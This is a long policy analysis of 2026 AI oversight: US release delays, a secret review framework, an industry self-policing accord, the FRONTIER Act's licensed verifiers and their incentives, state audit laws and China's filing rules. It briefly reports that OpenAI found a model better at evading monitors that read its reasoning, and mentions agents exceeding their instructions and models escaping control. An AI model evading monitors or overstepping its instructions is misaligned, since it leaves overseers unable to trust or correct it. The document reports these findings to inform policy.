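OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, after showing officials what the model could do, the company released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to an article in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

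On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government had delayed the launch for 12 days without issuing an order.

The government had little legal basis for this beyond OpenAI's consent. The June executive order allowed officials to help choose early partners, but they had not yet designed the procedure, and the order ruled out mandatory preclearance. OpenAI could in theory have refused. But Anthropic's two models were still under export controls when OpenAI agreed to wait, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks those controls implicitly threatened every other developer. This is hard to prove but very plausible, since OpenAI's managers knew the government had just restricted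 their main rival's models.

An informal request is in some ways harder to challenge than a formal order. Legion LegalTech could sue over Lutnick's letter, but a customer who went without GPT-5.6 for 12 days had no government decision to contest, because the restriction was OpenAI's choice. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" and hoped it would lead to a repeatable process for later models.

### The unpublished framework

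That process was due by 1 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials discussed it with industry the same week. It was still confidential on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place.

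Anthropic could have blocked METR's May review of the company, but that review was still more open than the government's, because the public knew it was under way. A government review could disappear without outsiders ever learning that it had started.

There are good reasons to keep the framework's tests secret. Developers could train on the questions, and a detailed account of which hacking skills worry the NSA could help hackers. But the government could still publish which kinds of model need review, how long a review may take, what grounds justify holding a model back and how a developer can object.

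Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only large companies have read the rules. The White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This omission is strange because a review before release matters more for models whose weights anyone can download than for Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off in an evening. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be made public.

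By mid-October the White House had still not released it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could shut out the UK's institute, which helped test Fable 5 and has about eight times CAISI's budget. That would leave fewer independent opinions about US models and more reliance on CAISI.

### Later models and the September accord

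OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review, a process Altman called "productive". The company began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The public does not know whether the review affected the timing. OpenAI itself held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's results in alignment tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions no government clearance. The government may have reviewed the model, but neither it nor OpenAI would have had to disclose the review.

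OpenAI published its own findings, classing GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and as High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it has released. It also found that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Of these dangers, the June order covers only cybersecurity, and OpenAI apparently still made the decisions about the others.

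Meanwhile the administration had turned towards self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. The companies promised four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
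- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei was more cautious, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

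The accord sets no penalties. It also leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) observes. A company could choose a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise. Even a strict auditor would only judge whether the company's controls work and have no say in whether to release a model.

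On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These commitments add little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have outside evaluators. OpenAI also has a board committee with more power than the accord requires. The commitments could change more at companies that have fewer such checks.

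The accord left the government with all the powers it had used in June. Lutnick withdrew the order against Anthropic but not the claim that export law allows such orders. The companies therefore police themselves knowing that the government may step in suddenly, without having to publish its reasons.

### CAISI's budget and its move towards the White House

CAISI receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's annual funding. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The NSA has its own experts, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them work on AI models.

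CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency is now also its acting director. After Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes general guidance. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency listed ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include using independent external auditors. The leadership of the organisation doing the training still decides whether to start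 or resume a risky training run.

On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier.

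Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Decision-makers are more likely to listen to a tester who works near them, and the Commerce Department did little to make CAISI influential. But working near them also makes it harder to report that a model the president has praised is unsafe, or that one he dislikes is fine. Publishing the results would reduce this danger, because outsiders could compare what CAISI found with what the White House decided.

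### Dividing power or relocating it

| Step | Who tested | Who decided on release | Legal basis | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May testing agreements | CAISI and other agencies | The developer | Voluntary agreements | Unnecessary, since CAISI could not stop a release |
| June export controls | Government, British and private testers before launch, then researchers who reported a bypass | The Commerce Secretary | Export control law, in a new interpretation | A lawsuit, or negotiation with the Secretary |
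| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, with a preview for officials | OpenAI, after waiting for the administration's approval | A request | None |
| August framework | The NSA, with a role for CAISI | The developer on paper, but the rules are secret | The June executive order | No enforceable right under the order |
| September accord | Company staff and an outside auditor | The developer | A voluntary pledge | Unnecessary, since the auditor cannot stop a release |

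The government's intervention did divide power in one respect. Anthropic could not overrule Lutnick, and its staff and investors could not force him out the way OpenAI's forced out directors in 2023. The government also answers to the people who would suffer most from a disaster. An official who weighed the total harm would block the hypothetical model with a 1% chance of disaster, which its developer would release.

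Inside the government, the roles have been moving closer together. The NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Commerce Secretary can stop a model, and CAISI's leaders are moving to the White House. Since October, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has led a new AI task force that reports to the president and the president's chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. All of these officials serve under the president, who can remove most of them at will. If they share a mistaken view or a political motive, they are likely to make the same errors, so consulting several of them adds little protection.

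The main effect of the events of 2026 was to move the final decision on releases from companies with a financial interest in release to an administration with its own political interests. The change was partial, because it applied only when officials chose to intervene, and developers kept control of nearly all training and internal use.

The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse such a system. The government could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could block one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that any has happened, but the public would probably not find out if one did.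 The think tank often criticises Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The administration's reasons deserve some weight. Models that can break into banks and power stations are a security problem, and the government knows things about foreign intelligence services that developers do not. It could use export powers immediately, whereas Congress still has not passed a broad AI law. Officials also worry about losing the lead to China. Clayton calls the technology a "national security issue" and rejects a pause because other countries would continue, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The June order also warns against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

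These reasons justify a power to act quickly in an emergency, but they are a weaker justification for keeping the rules secret months later. The last reason is also hard to reconcile with a secret approval system, because developers cannot plan around rules they have not seen. And an administration that wants above all to stay ahead of China may approve a model it ought to stop, so it could err towards release as easily as towards refusal.

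The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA has both the expertise and the access to catch the agency's mistakes. As a modest fix, it proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, but a civilian agency would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would make favouritism like that in the election example much easier to spot.

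The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has been in a dispute with Anthropic. A centre that contradicted the NSA would be disagreeing with part of its main customer. It would still provide a useful second opinion, particularly if Congress could read its reports, but it would have the same kind of dependence that weakens evaluators paid by developers.

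The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law letting the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes similar emergency powers, and other proposals would make testing mandatory. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that it does so through a transparent process set out in statute.

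The Commerce Department could start without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a formal export control listing the technical features of the models that concern it. Developers would then know before training a model whether they were likely to need a licence, and a court could examine a public rule instead of a private letter.

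## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a public rule for stopping models and require the biggest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It has not become law, and Trahan is rewriting it.

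### Regulatory markets

The design comes from an idea called regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Clark, then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is the law professor who talked to Anthropic about its Trust. Their scheme works roughly like this:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, but not the method.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can produce that result.
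3. Companies must buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators, which compete for their business.
4. The government checks how well the regulators do and withdraws licences from those that fail.

The attraction of private regulators is that they can hire experts and change their tests faster than a government office can, particularly one as small as CAISI. Fathom, a US nonprofit, has campaigned for a version of this approach in several states and in Congress. When the bill appeared, Fathom (2026) praised it for licensing competing verifiers and leaving them free to improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He points out that the bill avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date.

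The fourth step is the weak point. A government can judge a private regulator by results if failures are common, as with minor workplace accidents, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless verifier oversees five developers for ten years, and each has a 1% chance of a disaster each year. The chance of no disasters is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A careful verifier that kept the risk to 0.1% would have no disasters 95% of the time. So the careless verifier would probably look as good as the careful one for a decade. To tell them apart sooner, the government would have to examine the verifiers' work, which takes the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

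### Whom the bill covers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), counting those used in later fine-tuning. It sorts these companies into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
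|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register; report regularly on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Retain a licensed IVO |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that raised $20bn from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier, and if it released nothing, it would not have to publish anything about its models. The revenue test spares small firms, but spending alone would have been a better guide to danger.

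The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That will matter if training becomes more efficient and a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations turns out to be dangerous.

### What the verifier has to decide

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework, and everything the developer does to monitor and reduce risk, is good enough. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would therefore pass the audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

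The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

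This test is close to the calculation for society in the invented example. The model with a 1% chance of a $1,000bn disaster fails because its expected loss of $10bn exceeds its benefits of $4bn. The 0.1% model, with an expected loss of $1bn, passes. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of benefits, and developers tend to be optimistic about their products. If the developer persuaded its verifier that the first model was worth $12bn, that model would pass too.

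The test also does not require cheap precautions. A model with a 0.3% chance of causing the same disaster passes because its expected loss is $3bn. A $10m safeguard that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $1.5bn, but the verifier would not have to require it.

### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, how it would prescribe fixes and how it would keep up with the technology. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

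An IVO would lose its licence if, for example, its plan proved misleading, its methods became obsolete or it stopped being independent. It would also lose its licence if the models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This exception gives IVOs a legal reason to report problems in writing.

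If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first licence followed six months later, the biggest developers would have until the end of 2028 to retain an IVO, and its first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. Everyone could move faster than these deadlines require, but Anthropic trained two new models in less than four months in 2026.

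### Access and reports

Once hired, an IVO would have stronger rights than any evaluator has under the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have announced. The developer must give it timely access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. Security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. OpenAI might struggle to justify Apollo's list of approved staff contacts under that wording. The IVO's report must also describe any material limit on its access.

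The IVO sets its own schedule but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the government's copy. If the IVO decides that an earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident.

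These duties also cover models that a developer uses only internally. That is probably the bill's biggest improvement over release approval, which would have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face hack. Some in Congress wanted to go further after the hack. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, was seeking new wording on containment.

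The public sees less of the report than the government does. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why. The permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover much of the most useful material. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the IVO has no express right to tell the public that a redaction was unjustified.

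### A deficiency, day by day

Suppose an IVO finds a serious weakness in a developer's safeguards ten days before a new model's launch, and the developer wants to launch on time.

| Day | What happens | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO reports the weakness to the developer and the Under Secretary | None |
| 10 | The developer launches the model and publishes its own report on it | The model is on sale |
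| 14 | The developer's deadline for telling the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the weakness | None |
| 21 | The IVO's deadline for its opinion on whether that is adequate; here it says no | None |
| 30 | The developer's deadline for sending the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion, and for publishing the redacted assessment | None |

None of these steps blocks the release. Customers could use the model for 20 days before they could read about the weakness. The developer would have missed no deadline, and an intention to fix the problem later would satisfy the day-14 requirement. The IVO would have called the plan inadequate, but the bill lists no penalty for an inadequate plan.

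The Act penalises developers that fail to retain an IVO, deny it access, miss a deadline or mislead the government, with fines of up to $1m per violation per day. The hypothetical model that earns its developer $2bn a year brings in about $5.5m a day, so one continuing violation could cost 18% of that revenue. The maximum fine is far higher than under California's SB-53, and probably enough to make developers file reports on time.

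A court might still stop the launch if the developer's published framework ruled out launching with this weakness. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction if they do not. The framework would have to meet minimum federal requirements, but the developer would write it and would have good reason to avoid firm promises. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". It is unclear from the wording whether developers or verifiers would have to take that action, but a strict rule for developers would largely close the gap.

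If the IVO decides that the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, well before the launch on day 10. The Secretary can stop the launch but does not have to.

Fathom's main request for improving the bill was to add powers between these two extremes, so that the government could make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Such powers would help most in the ordinary case, where a verifier finds a problem that is not yet an emergency. A simple version would let the Under Secretary block a launch until the IVO had accepted the developer's fix. In the example, this would probably delay the launch by a few weeks.

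### The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders

The Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, whatever the size of the company. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model. The fine for disobeying is up to $10m per violation per day, which is more than the hypothetical model earns. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

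The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then show the developer the evidence, carry the burden of proof and decide within 30 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions if necessary.

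This is a large improvement on the secret letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Under the bill, Anthropic would have seen the government's evidence and known what it had to do to get the order lifted. But the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary picks, presides over the hearing. Courts cannot intervene before a final order unless the developer has a constitutional claim. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge reviewing them.

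It is also unclear how serious a risk must be before the Secretary can act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model with a 1% chance of disaster might qualify on the day it is ready for release, which would give the Secretary something close to a general power to approve releases. A court might well prefer a narrower reading that fits the word "emergency", but developers and verifiers would not know until a court ruled.

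Another clause makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is meant to prevent improvised controls, and a developer could sue over an action that violated it. An administration could try to get around it by giving a different reason for a restriction. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for example, was about foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might argue that such a concern is an ordinary export matter.

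### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under the bill, the developer chooses its IVO from those with a licence. The section on IVOs does not specify who pays, but the developer presumably does, since it has to "retain" the verifier. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. It has no equivalent clause for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

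Those regulations will be hard to write because an IVO must be independent of the AI industry, but most of its income may come from AI companies. If the Under Secretary defined independence strictly, only verifiers funded by donors or public money would qualify, and there are very few of those. A looser definition would admit consultancies that also sell services built on a developer's models.

The fear of capture arises as much from developers choosing their independent verification organisation (IVO) as from their paying it. Perhaps six to ten companies in the world would be large enough to need an IVO, so losing one client would hurt. Suppose an IVO earns $20m a year from each of three developers, and reporting a serious weakness brings a 25% chance of losing the client. Reporting would then cost it $5m on average. If it keeps quiet and the government finds out, it loses its licence and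 all $60m. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable if the chance of getting caught is below about 8%.

Competition among verifiers makes this problem worse if developers shop for leniency, but reduces it if investors, insurers or customers insist on a strict verifier. Fathom expects verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". For most private companies that would include being sued, but the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from nearly all claims arising from a catastrophe. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

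A decent reason for the immunity is that a single disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and without protection the small nonprofits with the most expertise might refuse the work. The clause does not protect developers. The immunity leaves an IVO with little to lose except its licence, which makes the government's ability to spot bad work even more important.

The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings could help with that, and the extra assessment could be assigned to a different IVO. If the government repeated a fifth of all assessments, and each repeat had a 50% chance of exposing a concealed weakness, the chance of getting caught would be 10%, which is just enough in the example to make honesty the better choice.

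A more thorough remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The government could assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. In an experiment in India, a similar arrangement made pollution auditors more truthful. The bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers, though only to cover the cost of registration, so a larger levy would not need a new collection system. The bill also has GAO report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry and whether there are enough of them, so its drafters evidently share some of the worry about independence.

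### How much assurance a verifier can give

Two papers from 2026 help in judging what an IVO's approval would be worth. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a light audit from a rigorous one. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. At the lowest, AAL-1, they examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them.

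H.R. 9925 does not use this scale or any other. Its IVOs would have an ongoing role and deep access, so their work would rank well above a short test of a finished model. But they would rely on developers to hand over documents on request, and the bill does not require methods that could defeat a determined deception. Stating the level on the front page of each report would take almost no effort and would make it harder for a developer to present a light check as a thorough one.

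In the other paper, the study of IVO design published in November, Kalkar and colleagues named five things that developers largely control today. The bill would remove only some of them from developers' control.

| What developers control today | Under H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|
| What gets tested | The IVO decides, following a plan that the government has approved |
| Who does the testing | The developer chooses from licensed IVOs |
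| Who pays | Unstated, but presumably the developer |
| What the public learns | The developer publishes and redacts, subject to government review |
| How to interpret the results | The IVO signs an opinion, though the developer also writes a summary |

Licensing also does little to prevent the ideological "monoculture" that worries some of the people Kalkar and colleagues cite. If the government approves several IVOs whose staff trained together and use the same tests, a developer can change verifier without getting a substantially different opinion. The Under Secretary could favour applicants with unfamiliar methods, but the bill does not require this. An IVO may hire specialist subcontractors, which could add some variety.

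### State audit laws

States have moved faster than Congress, as the 2026 laws in Illinois and California show.

| | Legal status | Who must use an outside checker | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Large developers | Every year |
| California's 2026 law | Passed; the state will designate verifiers | Nobody | When a developer chooses |
| H.R. 9925 compliance audit | Not law | Large developers | Every year |
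| H.R. 9925 IVO assessment | Not law | Very large developers | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months |

Of the four, only Illinois has a compulsory audit that is on course to happen. California's approach resembles a voluntary quality mark, which may attract careful developers but doesn't bind careless ones. California's earlier law, SB-53, also requires developers to publish their safety frameworks.

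The FRONTIER Act could remove much of this. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe.

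The bill might also leave a gap of up to a year in which neither state nor federal rules on frameworks and audits are in force. Its ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit.

Industry groups want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is fair for AI law in general but weak here, since few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to overriding the states for three years, which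 he called "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in an earlier draft, whereas the ban in H.R. 9925 covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

### The rewrite and the new Congress

That earlier draft was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page proposal that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The two then split the draft into separate bills and spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models.

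Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, though he also wanted some flaws fixed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Later that month, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" but hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

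The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version. Its most important change is a move to floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Illinois could then keep any part of its audit law that was stricter than the federal rules. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, one requires more frequent audits and the other gives auditors better access.

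The new version would also broaden the duty to report safety incidents. Developers would face audits and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to create more advanced AI with few people involved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes these details to Politico. Covering recursive self-improvement would fill a gap, because the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic does not fit neatly into any of the July bill's three kinds of catastrophe, although it may make all of them more likely.

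Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is too early to tell whether she has changed who pays the verifiers or what happens after they find a problem.

H.R. 9925 will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House may well pass Trahan's version. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would also have to sign it, and his administration has so far preferred to let companies police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but its *Priorities And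 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Floor preemption probably makes the bill harder to pass, because a single national rulebook was the main thing it offered to Republicans and the industry.

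## State approval in China and supervision in the European Union

China and the European Union already have laws in force on advanced AI models. In China, a company needs government approval before offering a generative AI service to the public. In the European Union, a company can release a model without prior approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to inspect and restrict it.

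### Filing a service in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment of any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any chatbot. The provider must also file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the provider applies to the CAC's office in its province and files the underlying algorithm separately with the national office. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed registers the app with the local office.

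By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services nationally and registered 955 apps locally, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* recorded totals of 796 and 481 at the end of February. These figures do not show how many models or developers there are, since one model can support many services.

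A company that skips filing can lose its product. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Foreign companies have to file too. Apple and Samsung completed the process for AI services on their phones in July 2026, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

Filing a model in Beijing takes two months on average. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials there offer companies one-on-one guidance, and that the city has 216 filed models, the most in the country. The guidance probably improves applications, but an office that guides companies through the process and publicises how many have passed also has a reason not to fail many of them.

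### What the provider tests

The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and describes how a provider should assess its own service. The provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and tests the model on random samples.

| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
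|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions on 17 of those risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

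The provider also checks its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The limit on refusals is a sensible feature. Without it, a provider could pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

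The 90% pass mark is an average across the whole question bank, so a model can pass despite failing every question on some risks. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 questions, of which as few as 50 can cover a political risk such as separatism. A model that failed every question on four such risks would get 200 wrong and could still score 90%. The refusal test would probably catch it, but that test covers only 17 of the 31 risks.

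The provider also writes the test questions, so it could train its model on them. One of the standard's suggested training measures is to improve the model with a bank of risky questions and then test it again. If a provider uses the same bank for training and testing, a good score may show only that the model has learned those questions. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so some of the companies whose models are tested also helped to set the pass marks.

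Regulators and outside evaluators can use the standard as a reference for their own checks. It gives inspection methods, such as sampling at least 10% of a provider's records on its data sources, but does not specify which tests the provincial and national offices must run themselves. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it how much an approval depends on the state's own testing rather than the company's paperwork.

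### Political content and severe risks

The first eight of the standard's 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting separatism, as well as terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine more are types of discrimination. The other 14 concern commercial wrongdoing, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

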